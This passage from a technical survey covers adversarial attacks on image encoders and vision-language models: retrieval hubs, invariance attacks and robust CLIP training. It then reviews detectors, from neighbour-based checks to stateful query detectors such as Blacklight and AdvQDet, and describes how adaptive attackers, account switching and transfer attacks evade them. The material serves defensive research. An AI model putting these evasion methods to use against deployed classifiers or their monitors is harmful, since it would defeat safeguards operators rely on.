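An attacker can also aim one image at many targets. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) altered single images to make them hubs, which a search engine returns for many unrelated searches. They tested ImageBind, an encoder that places pictures, text and sound in one shared space, on 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions. One altered image, designed using only 100 of the captions, ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000, while the strongest natural hub in the collection ranked first for 102.

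Adversarial changes work so well here because pictures and text occupy separate regions of the shared space. A photograph and its own caption had an average cosine of only 0.311, so an image could rank first in a search with a fairly low score. The altered images had an average cosine of 0.392 with the captions.

Searches with a picture as the query were more resistant. On photographs of birds, the altered image ranked first for between 4.1% and 20.0% of queries, depending on the encoder. In the most resistant case, it beat the strongest natural hub by a factor of only 1.9.

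A high threshold makes a detector even harder to attack in this way, because the average cosine between one embedding and a large set of others can't exceed the square root of the set's own average pairwise cosine. ImageBind's caption embeddings had an average pairwise cosine of 0.219, which gives a limit of 0.47, and Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454 for the centre of the captions. For the varied photographs that gave ResNet-18 an average cosine of 0.56, the limit is about 0.75, so no single image could exceed a threshold of 0.95 with most of them.

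This protection disappears when the stored pictures are alike. If frames from one car park camera have an average cosine of 0.95 with each other, the ceiling rises to 0.97, and one altered image could match most of the store. The ceiling is also higher for a hub aimed at a small group of similar pictures than for one aimed at the whole store.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested a defence that lowers the scores of images that come up for too many typical searches. The defence cut the share of captions for which a general hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero, but hubs aimed at groups of related captions still ranked first for 95.3% of their target captions, down from 100%. Hubs transferred unpredictably between encoders. Those built without access to the target encoder ranked first for about 76% of captions on two of the four encoders and for at most 0.2% on the other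 two.

### Content that the network ignores

Jacobsen and colleagues studied what they call excessive invariance, a network's failure to react to meaningful changes in its input, whereas most research on adversarial examples concerns networks that react too strongly to meaningless changes. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the image's content changes enough that a person would label it differently, but the network's output stays the same.

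Researchers built a reversible ImageNet classifier, which lets them compute the input image for any chosen output. Its final representation contains the 1,000 class scores and other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the class scores of one picture with the other numbers from a second picture. The resulting images mostly looked like the second picture but had exactly the first picture's class scores. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18, so it wasn't an unusually poor classifier. A related attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 caused the same kind of failure, though the scores matched only approximately.

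Two images with identical class scores could, however, have embeddings with a low cosine similarity. The final layer of a ResNet turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000, so the embedding can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. The result therefore shows most directly how much an image can change without affecting its class scores, and is weaker evidence that the penultimate layer has lost the same content. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this insensitivity to the usual cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to represent the rest of the image's content.

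### Encoders trained for robustness

The main reply to these attacks is to train the encoder so that small changes can't move its embeddings far. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, do this with a method called FARE, which further trains CLIP's image encoder without using labels or text. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, the loss for a picture x is

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

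where the maximum is over all altered pictures z in which no colour value differs from x by more than ε. Training searches for the alteration that does the most damage and adjusts the weights to bring its embedding back to where the original encoder placed the unaltered picture. The new encoder therefore stays compatible with software built for the old one.

A small loss also limits how far the cosine can fall. Suppose φ₀(x) has length 10, and the new embeddings of x and of every permitted z lie within a distance of 1 from it. Each is then at most 5.7 degrees from φ₀(x), so they are at most 11.5 degrees from each other and their cosine is at least 0.98. Training can't guarantee this for new images, because it only approximates the maximum, and only on the training images. It can reduce the stretch factors so that even the worst change has a small effect, but it can't close the 73-fold gap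 between random and worst-case changes, which follows from the dimensions alone.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders inside LLaVA, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. They compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains CLIP to classify altered ImageNet pictures correctly. The figures below are averages over two captioning and two question-answering tasks, and higher is better.

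| Image encoder | Unaltered pictures | Attacks up to 2/255 | Attacks up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at ε = 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at ε = 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at ε = 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at ε = 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The stronger FARE encoder loses 11 points on unaltered pictures, and an attack still removes more than half of what is left. This is an improvement over the original CLIP, which fails almost completely under attack, but it is far from full protection. The extra training takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

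Schlarmann and colleagues give two likely causes for TeCoA's larger losses. TeCoA trains against a fixed list of ImageNet classes, which can distort the embeddings of everything else. Its loss function also uses cosine similarity, so training doesn't control the length of the embedding, even though LLaVA uses that length. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also treats overfitting as a weakness of TeCoA, and proposes guiding the training with better text instead of abandoning text.

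These tests cover captioning and question answering, so they are weak evidence about finding near-duplicates. The most relevant result is in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), which used CLIP encoders with the same kind of unsupervised robust training to measure image similarity. Without further training on human judgments, they agreed with people better than existing measures did, so robustness did not worsen ordinary similarity judgments. In a filter for sexual and other unsuitable images, a small change could completely defeat the standard measures, while the robust one stayed accurate.

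A robust encoder is trained to give an adversarial example and its original nearly the same embedding, so it should miss fewer altered copies. For the same reason, it won't help separate hostile copies from harmless ones. An attacker who can't move the robust encoder's embedding far may still be able to flip the label of a separate classifier that lacks this training.

Robustness has another drawback, because a small change to the pixels sometimes changes what a picture shows. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to invariance-based examples, in which the correct class changes but the model's answer doesn't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*,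 then made small changes that altered an image's class according to human labellers, while staying within the range where some models provably keep their answer. Those models were wrong because they kept their answer as guaranteed. Both results concern classifiers, but the same problem applies to an encoder that must ignore every change below a fixed size. Such an encoder would treat two X-rays as copies if they differed only in a faint shadow that matters to a doctor.

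## Checking a single image against clean reference images

An adversarial change moves an image's embedding, so a detector can check which clean images have embeddings close to the new one. If the classifier labels a picture "cat" but the clean pictures with similar embeddings mostly show dogs, the label is suspect. This check needs only a collection of clean labelled images, usually the classifier's own training set, and no record of earlier queries.

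### Scoring a label by its neighbours

Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, tested a simple version of this check. The classifier first gives the incoming image q a label c. The detector then takes the embedding of q at a chosen layer, finds the k training images with the nearest embeddings, and calculates how much of this neighbourhood has the label c:

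s(q, c) = Σ wᵢ · 1{cᵢ = c} / Σ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is the label of the i-th nearest neighbour, wᵢ is its weight, and 1{cᵢ = c} is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over the k neighbours. The detector rejects the label if the score is below a threshold.

The weights can all be 1, or closer neighbours can get larger weights of 1/i or 1/d², where i is the neighbour's rank and d is its distance. Suppose the classifier labels a picture "dog" and its five nearest neighbours are, in order, a dog, two cats, a dog and a cat. The score is 0.40 with equal weights and 0.55 with weights of 1/i. If the first neighbour is at distance 1 and the others are at distance 2, weights of 1/d² give 0.63.

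Carrara and colleagues reasoned that a correct label is very unlikely to have almost no support, though it doesn't need the highest score of all classes. In their first experiment, which used 1,000 neighbours, a threshold of about 0.002 was already useful. With equal weights, that threshold corresponds to only two neighbours with the predicted label.

### Detection rates on two networks

The first experiment used OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, and 1,000 pictures that it labelled correctly. Two attacks with full access to the network altered each picture to try to make OverFeat give it a randomly chosen wrong label. The fast gradient sign (FGS) attack computes how changing each colour value affects the network's error, then moves every value by the same amount ε in the direction that favours the wrong label. The slower L-BFGS attack searches for the smallest change that produces the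 wrong label.

At a threshold of about 0.002, the detector flagged more than 50% of the L-BFGS images and more than 40% of the FGS images, while flagging fewer than 2% of the clean images that the network had labelled correctly. A higher threshold caught about 80% of the attacks while flagging fewer than 10% of these clean images. The paper counts clean images as the positives, so its "false positives" are attacks that the detector missed.

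At these rates, most alarms on ordinary traffic would still be false. If 1% of queries were adversarial, a detection rate of 50% with a false positive rate of 2% would give a precision of about 20%. A detection rate of 80% with a false positive rate of 10% would give about 7%.

To compare layers, Carrara and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector missed attacks at the same rate as it flagged clean images. An accuracy of 85% means that it catches 85% of attacks and flags 15% of clean images, while 50% is no better than guessing. The table shows equal-weight results for pool5 (the last convolutional layer after average pooling) and fc7 (the penultimate layer).

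| OverFeat embedding | L-BFGS attack | FGS attack |
|---|---|---|
| pool5, unchanged | 70.7% | 69.9% |
| pool5, scaled to length 1 | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| pool5, reduced to 256 numbers and whitened | 86.4% | 83.4% |
| fc7, unchanged | 77.0% | 87.8% |
| fc7, scaled to length 1 | 64.7% | 86.2% |

The study measured straight-line distance, but when embeddings are scaled to length 1, this gives the same nearest neighbours as cosine similarity. The last row therefore directly tests cosine similarity on the penultimate layer, and its 64.7% is the lowest figure in the table. Discarding the length lowered the result against the L-BFGS attack by 12 points, which supports the idea that length helps to show whether a single image is abnormal. But the same scaling improved the results for pool5, so this doesn't hold for every layer.

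The second experiment used Inception V3, a later network, and pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. It compared a one-step FGS attack with an iterative attack that took 20 smaller steps towards a chosen wrong class. Both attacks could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows accuracy with weights of 1/d² and lists the network's blocks from early to late.

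| Inception V3 block | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| mixed 5b | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| mixed 6a | 68.8% | 74.4% |
| mixed 6d | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| mixed 7a | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| mixed 7b | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| mixed 7c | 74.5% | 52.8% |

The penultimate layer averages each grid of the last block, mixed 7c. A detector using this layer performed close to chance against the iterative attack, while one using a middle block reached 85%.

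### Why the penultimate layer alone is weak

The classifier computes its label from the same embedding that the detector checks. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the larger one decides the label, with clean dogs near (10, 0) and clean cats near (0, 10). An attack that only just changes a dog's label to "cat" might leave the embedding at (4.9, 5.1). Its cosine similarity is 0.69 with the centre of the dogs and 0.72 with the centre of the cats, so its neighbours are probably a mixture and the detector's score is low. But the class scores are also nearly tied, so the classifier's confidence would already have revealed the problem.

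A more convincing attack might move the embedding to (1, 9). The cosine with the centre of the cats is then 0.99, all the nearest neighbours are cats, and the score for "cat" is 1. The detector accepts the wrong label because the embedding resembles a cat's.

Neural collapse makes an attack more likely to move the embedding towards clean images of the wrong class. To raise the score of a wrong class b, the attack increases w_b · h, and in a collapsed network w_b points towards the mean of class b. If collapse were complete, the classifier would already choose the class with the nearest mean, so a neighbour check on the same vector would add very little. Most encoders collapse only partly, which may be why the check still worked fairly well against the one-step attack.

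Earlier layers may still place an adversarial image among others of its true class, because the attack changes the pixels only slightly and its effect on the embedding often grows from layer to layer. But the earliest layers don't separate classes well even for clean images, so a middle layer can be the best compromise, as it was for Inception V3.

This advantage holds only if the attacker targets the final label. Sabour and colleagues' method for creating collisions can target the embedding at any layer, including a middle one.

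A neighbour check is also less reliable when classes look alike. OverFeat labelled an adversarial image of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog as a Bernese mountain dog, and the image scored 0.11, far above the threshold. An image of a bikini that it labelled a pomegranate scored only 0.01.

### Three related detectors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, extended the neighbour check to every layer. At each one, their method uses cosine similarity to find the 75 nearest training images. It then counts how many neighbours, across all layers, have a label other than the candidate label j:

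α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x with a label other than j

The method compares this count with the counts for a separate set of clean labelled images. The credibility of j is the share of these clean images with a count at least as high. For example, suppose 60 of an image's 300 neighbours across four layers have a label other than j, and 30 of 750 clean images have a count of 60 or more. The credibility of j is then 4%. The method outputs the most credible label, so it can sometimes correct a wrong one.

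On traffic signs altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which here stopped just past the decision boundary, accuracy rose from 3.0% to 74.5%. On signs altered by an iterative attack that ran for a fixed number of steps, it rose only from 6.5% to 13.6%. Most of the remaining wrong labels had low credibility, so a detector could still have flagged many of them.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) ignores labels and considers how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If clean embeddings fill a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid, it takes in eight times as many. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated the dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

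LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]

Neighbour distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 3.3, while distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give about 19. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have higher values because they lie slightly off the surface formed by clean images of one class, and their neighbours come from several such surfaces. Their detector estimates LID at every layer using straight-line distance, and a small trained classifier combines the results. On CIFAR-10, its AUC ranged from 0.82 for a one-step attack to 0.998 for an iterative one. Some of the harmless images in this test had random noise as large as the adversarial changes, so the detector wasn't just reacting to noise.

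The third method uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from a class mean relative to the normal variation in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, defined the score as

M(x) = max over c of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the mean embedding of class c and Σ is the covariance within classes. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but 100 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. The method can therefore flag an embedding that lies close to the wrong class's mean but differs from it in a direction where clean images hardly vary. This partly addresses the weakness of the penultimate layer.

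The final version adds scores from earlier layers, which often separated clean from abnormal images better than the penultimate layer did. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999 against four attacks it was trained on. When it was trained only on the one-step attack, its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.78 against DeepFool, which searches for a small change that crosses the nearest decision boundary.

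| Detector | Layers | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour score | One chosen layer | Straight-line distance |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | All | Cosine similarity |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | All | Straight-line distance |
| Mahalanobis, basic version | Penultimate only | Mahalanobis distance |
| Mahalanobis, final version | Several, early to late | Mahalanobis distance |

None of these designs uses cosine similarity on the penultimate layer alone. Their results therefore can't be used to support a detector that does.

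### How the detectors fared against adaptive attacks

All these detection rates come from attacks that tried to fool only the classifier. An adaptive attacker also tries to get past the detector, and detectors' early record against such attackers is poor. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) surveyed ten detectors and concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to them. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reduced the accuracy of four more defences to 0% without the detectors flagging any of the attacks.

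Detectors have done better in tests by their own designers. When Papernot and McDaniel attacked their method on handwritten digits, they succeeded on 19.6% of images with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the altered digits were ambiguous even to people. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) later reported an attack that reduced the method's accuracy on digits to 17.44% with changes of up to 0.2.

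Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack failed on every image when their LID detector used all layers. But *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found LID ineffective against transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples built on another network. This is a serious weakness because single-image checks are most needed against these attacks.

Recent work gives little reason to revise this picture. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors can look effective against fixed attacks but fail once an attacker includes the detector's score in the search. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) describes images that have changed so much that people struggle to recognise them, but that keep their original label. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images, while detectors based on the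 classifier's confidence flagged none. An adaptive attacker then evaded the Mahalanobis detector without loss of success. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary adversarial examples, which involve small changes and a wrong label.

Other recent detectors use CLIP. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that even small attacks measurably change the cosine similarity between an image's CLIP embedding and that of the original. A deployed detector doesn't have the original, so the method uses a short list of similarity scores. Using a separate encoder means the detector doesn't rely on the classifier's own embedding, but an attacker who knows about the encoder could target it and the classifier together.

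Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, studied attacks on CLIP itself. Their detector measures how similar an image is to many general text descriptions. To test whether the image's embedding is stable, it also computes the average cosine between that embedding and those of slightly altered copies. In their comparison, the detector did better than those based on the geometry of CLIP's embeddings, and it kept much of its performance on attacks it had not trained on. They also tested detector-aware attacks, but the history of deep k-nearest neighbours shows why independent attacks are needed too.

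### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Suppose a detector labels a clean image x correctly and, for every altered image within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

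The classifier receives an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label for x̂. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image. The search must succeed because x is in this range. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it is correct.

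The proof shows that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier without any extra training data. This classifier would be too slow to use in practice, because it would have to search every image in the range, which is an intractable optimisation problem for a deep network. The proof therefore doesn't show that robust detection is impossible.

Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier of this kind would be a surprising breakthrough. Nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers much more robust, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data is the main limit. This judgment about current methods could change, but it is a reason to treat a claim of robust detection at ε with as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at ε/2.

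Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best of the time. The results for the Mahalanobis detector implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 10/255, while the best known classifier reached 59%. The implied figures were probably so high because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which provide little evidence about the worst case.

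Methods with mathematical guarantees fit the argument much better. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255. The option to reject images therefore gave similar accuracy at twice the distance, which is about the maximum gain under the theorem.

The theorem applies to attackers who can find the worst change within a fixed distance. A detector may still catch attackers who don't know the detector exists or can't search effectively. The theorem also assumes that the detector's output depends only on the image, so it doesn't cover detectors that use earlier queries.

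## Comparing each query with earlier queries

Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover stateful detectors, which look for the run of nearly identical images that a query-based attack almost always produces.

### The algorithm

A detector based on embeddings handles each new image x in five steps:

1. An encoder E computes the embedding E(x).
2. The system searches a store of embeddings from earlier queries for the ones most similar to E(x).
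3. It compares the highest similarity, or the average over the k nearest embeddings, with a threshold μ.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the classifier labels the image as usual. If it is above, the system refuses the query, bans the account or returns the answer it gave to the matching earlier query.
5. The system adds E(x) to the store.

With cosine similarity and a single best match, the detector flags x when

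max over stored images x_k of cos(E(x), E(x_k)) > μ

Using the average in step 3, rather than the highest similarity alone, means the detector flags fewer images. Suppose a new image's five highest similarities are 0.97, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. The highest exceeds a threshold of 0.95, but the average is only 0.66, so a detector that averages over five neighbours would not flag the image. This could be a user who has uploaded one photograph twice. In the middle of an attack, the five similarities might be 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97, and both rules would flag the image. The drawback of averaging is that the detector can't flag anything until it has stored k queries.

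### A trained encoder and 50 neighbours

Chen and colleagues averaged the straight-line distance from each query to its 50 nearest neighbours among earlier queries. Their detector flags a query when this average falls below a threshold. To choose the number of neighbours, k, they calculated the threshold that would flag 0.1% of the training images for each value of k. A higher threshold forces an attacker to make the queries more different from each other. They chose 50 because the threshold rose steeply up to about that point and only slowly after it, while a larger k would have delayed detection further.

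The detector compares embeddings rather than pixels because a pixel comparison would miss slightly shifted or rotated copies. Comparing pixels would also require storing every picture in full, which takes more space and keeps users' images for longer than necessary.

The embedding of a plain classifier would have solved the storage problem, but ordinary training rewards the correct label and doesn't directly reward placing a picture close to its own altered copies. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their classifier further on pairs of pictures with a contrastive loss:

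L = ‖e_i − e_p‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖²)

The embeddings e_i and e_p come from a picture and an altered version of it, and e_j and e_n come from two different pictures. The first term of the loss pulls matching embeddings together, and the second pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m, which was √10 (about 3.16). For example, two different pictures whose embeddings are 2 apart add 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss, while two that are 4 apart add nothing.

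Vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so an encoder can reach this margin only by using longer embeddings. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it might separate images less well than the distance the encoder was trained on.

Against attackers who knew about the detector and made small alterations, the encoder and pixel distance produced almost the same number of detections. When the alterations were larger, the encoder produced four to eight times as many.

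Chen and colleagues first ran two existing attacks unmodified. The Boundary attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. The NES attack needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, because they could continue after each detection. In practice, the attacker would lose an account with each detection, so the Boundary attack would need nearly 300 accounts to produce one adversarial example.

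The detector clears the account's history after each detection and then needs 50 stored queries before it can flag the next one, so it can flag at most one query in 51. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, suggest dividing the number of detections by the maximum possible. For the Boundary attack the maximum is 14,720/51, or about 289, and for NES it is about 6,376. The detector made practically 100% of the possible detections in both cases.

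Zheng and colleagues also applied the detector to adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker surrounds their own pictures with a pattern that makes someone else's classifier do a different job, such as sorting medical images with a network trained on everyday objects. An attacker without access to the weights also needs many similar queries to design this pattern, and the detector was highly effective against the attack. This is good evidence that the method responds to searching through similar queries, and so can detect more than one kind of attack.

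### One store per user or one for everybody

Chen and colleagues kept a separate store of query embeddings for each account and assumed that opening an account requires something such as a verified phone number or a credit card. Each store needs little space. They calculated that an account sending 1,800 queries a minute, then the limit for Google's image service, would send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. Storing an embedding of 256 two-byte numbers for each query would take 5.5 gigabytes.

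*Blacklight* (Li, Shan et al., 2022) argues that per-account detection can't stop a determined attacker because accounts are too cheap. In its example, an attack of 328 queries switched to a new account after every ban. The detector flagged 6 of the queries and answered the other 322. If the queries from all users are kept in one store, switching accounts doesn't help the attacker, because each new query is still compared with those sent from the earlier accounts.

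Accidental matches become more common as a shared store grows. If two strangers upload the same news photograph, their queries will match, which can't happen with separate stores. A match in a shared store therefore doesn't show that the same person sent both queries.

Searching also takes longer. When Li, Shan and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into a single store, Chen and colleagues' detector took 12 seconds to check each new query on a desktop processor. The classifier took 50 milliseconds on a graphics card.

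### Hashes in place of embeddings

Blacklight avoids the slow search by replacing embeddings with hashes. It adds a secret random pattern to the picture, groups the colour values into bins, and hashes every window of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for ImageNet pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 windows, but Blacklight keeps only 50 of the hashes. It flags a query if more than 25 of them match those of a single earlier query.

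Each value belongs to only 20 windows, so moving one value to another bin leaves about 3,000 hashes unchanged. The chance of a match falls quickly as more windows change. With these settings, a formula from the 2020 version of *Blacklight* gives a match probability of at most about 44% when half of the windows differ and about 0.1% when 70% differ.

The system checks hashes only for exact matches, so it can look them up in an index instead of measuring the distance to every stored query. With a million CIFAR-10 queries stored, a check took 4 to 8 milliseconds, and the time did not grow with the size of the store.

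Li, Shan and colleagues tested eight attacks on four image collections, and Blacklight detected every attack. On average, it first flagged a query after 2 to 8 queries, or 18 to 42 for the Boundary attack. When they rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This worked because Blacklight flagged more than 96% of the queries in every attack except Boundary. For Boundary, it flagged about 64% on three of the collections and 95% on ImageNet.

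Blacklight avoids perceptual hashes, which tolerate ordinary edits, because they match harmless pictures with each other too often. In a test with Flickr photographs, one such hash, dhash, wrongly flagged more than 10% of them. Blacklight received 80,000 photographs for each of 20 search words, such as "daisy" and "teapot", in the same test and flagged an average of 0.37%.

That figure excludes exact copies, which Li, Shan and colleagues removed beforehand. There were about 1,036 for each search word, and Blacklight would have flagged them all because identical images have identical hashes. Including them would raise the average to about 1.7%, which is closer to the rate an operator should expect if users often send the same file twice.

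*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) instead uses a perceptual hash. Like Blacklight, it compares each query with those of all users and rejects the ones it flags.

### CLIP embeddings tuned for attack queries

In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) returned to comparing embeddings, but used cosine similarity. Their detector computes embeddings with CLIP's image encoder, which is separate from the classifier it protects. It flags a query if its highest cosine similarity to any stored query exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.95 for datasets of small images and 0.90 for datasets of larger images.

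| Detector | Stored for each query | Comparison | Store | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Embedding of 256 numbers | Average distance to 50 nearest | One per user | Ban the account |
| Blacklight | 50 hashes | Number of shared hashes | All users | Reject the query |
| PIHA | Perceptual hash | Number of differing bits | All users | Reject the query |
| AdvQDet | Embedding of 512 numbers | Highest cosine similarity | All users | Return the stored answer |

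None of these detectors uses the penultimate layer of an ordinary classifier unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that the hardest part is finding an encoder that produces highly similar embeddings for any two queries made from the same picture, even when an attacker has altered them to avoid a match. Plain CLIP isn't trained for this, and small adversarial changes can change its embeddings substantially.

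Wang and colleagues therefore tuned CLIP on ImageNet. They added 20 vectors, called prompt tokens, to the vectors for each image's patches, and trained only those 20.

The training loss starts from two altered versions of each picture, as in SimCLR. For a matching pair of embeddings u and v, it is

ℓ(u, v) = −log [ exp(cos(u, v)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(u, z)/τ) ]

where the sum covers v and the embeddings of the other pictures in the batch, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch has only two other embeddings, whose cosines with u are 0.5 and 0.4. If the matching pair has a cosine of 0.9, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If its cosine is only 0.6, the fraction falls to 0.67 and the loss rises to 0.41. Training therefore makes versions of one picture more similar to each other than to other pictures.

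The full loss adds a second term with equal weight. This term applies the same formula to both versions after an attack on the encoder has changed each of their colour values by up to 8/255. It trains the encoder to match adversarially altered copies, which SimCLR's training does not include.

On ImageNet, the average similarity of attack queries was close to 1, and the gap between attack and harmless queries widened as Wang and colleagues added prompt tokens. This suggests the tuning helps, but averages don't show how many more attacks the tuned encoder detects than plain CLIP at a fixed threshold.

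### How quickly AdvQDet detects attacks

Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on five image collections: CIFAR-10, traffic signs, ImageNet, flowers and pets. They attacked 1,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and 100 from each of the other collections, allowing up to 100,000 queries per picture. Without a detector, 90% of the attacks succeeded. The table shows averages over all combinations of attack and collection.

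| Detector | Detected within 3 queries | Detected within 5 queries | Average queries to first detection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 49% | 50% | 27.12 | 1% |
| PIHA | 32% | 39% | 51.03 | 5% |
| AdvQDet | 97% | 99% | 2.66 | 0% |

AdvQDet detects attacks after an average of 2.66 queries. The minimum is 2, because the first query has no earlier one to match. Most attacks begin with the clean image, often followed by a copy with random noise and then the first adversarial image. AdvQDet therefore often flags an attack before any adversarial image has arrived. At that point it has only matched an image with a noisy copy, and two uploads of one compressed photograph could produce a similar match.

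The detection rates also overstate AdvQDet's advantage against ordinary attacks. Blacklight detected almost none of the HSJA, QEBA and SurFree attacks within five queries, but it flagged them after about 7 to 11 queries on average, and none succeeded. Those attacks usually needed hundreds or thousands of queries, so the delay made little difference. Speed matters more against the Square attack, which needed an average of only 17 queries on CIFAR-10, but both AdvQDet and Blacklight flagged it on the second query.

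On traffic signs, Blacklight was faster than AdvQDet at detecting one version of the NES attack, catching all attempts within three queries compared with AdvQDet's 95%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of random noise in that attack's queries, which disturbs CLIP's embeddings more than Blacklight's hashes. The seven attacks are not fully independent tests, because QEBA is a variant of HSJA and the detection figures for the two are identical or nearly identical on every collection.

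The results also depend on how researchers set up an attack. Blacklight needed an average of 42 queries to detect the Boundary attack on ImageNet in its designers' test and 238 in Wang and colleagues' test.

Wang and colleagues also tested AdvQDet on an attack against image-captioning models. AdvQDet detected the attack within three queries, although they had tuned its encoder only on ImageNet images.

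### Storage and search costs

Each AdvQDet embedding has 512 numbers and takes up 2,048 bytes at four bytes per number. Wang and colleagues estimate that storing embeddings for 100 queries from each of a million users would take 190.73 gigabytes, or 95.37 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

They also timed the search on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Comparing one embedding with a million others took 8.29 milliseconds at four bytes per number and 2.63 milliseconds at two bytes. Chen and colleagues' detector took 12 seconds to search a store of the same size, though that test ran on a desktop processor. Using embeddings therefore doesn't have to make searches slow.

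The speed test used 1 million embeddings, but the storage estimate is for 100 million. If search time grows in proportion, each search would take about 0.8 seconds, or 0.26 seconds at two bytes per number. Wang and colleagues suggest standard indexes for approximate search, which avoid comparing the query with every stored embedding. Such an index can miss the closest match, but this should matter little for attack queries because they usually have many close matches.

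### The missing false positive rate

Wang and colleagues do not report a measured false positive rate at either threshold. In an appendix, they define the rate as the probability that two harmless images have a similarity of at least μ. They argue that a strong encoder can keep this rate low because natural images are spread out, while an attack's queries are close together. This is reasonable to expect for unrelated pictures, but without a measured false positive rate, the detection rates of 97% and 99% can't show how useful the detector would be in practice.

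The definition also covers only a single pair. If an operator stores 100 million embeddings and wants to flag no more than 1% of harmless queries, the false-match rate per pair must be no higher than about one in ten billion, assuming matches are independent. A test on a few thousand pictures couldn't establish a rate that low.

The argument also does not apply to harmless near-duplicates. The first term of the training loss trains the encoder to match ordinary altered copies of a picture, so AdvQDet should be especially good at matching a photograph with a cropped or recoloured version uploaded by another user. The code is public, so an operator could measure how often this happens on their own traffic.

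Blacklight's designers did measure false positives, which makes their results easier to judge even though their detector is slower to react.

### Adaptive attacks

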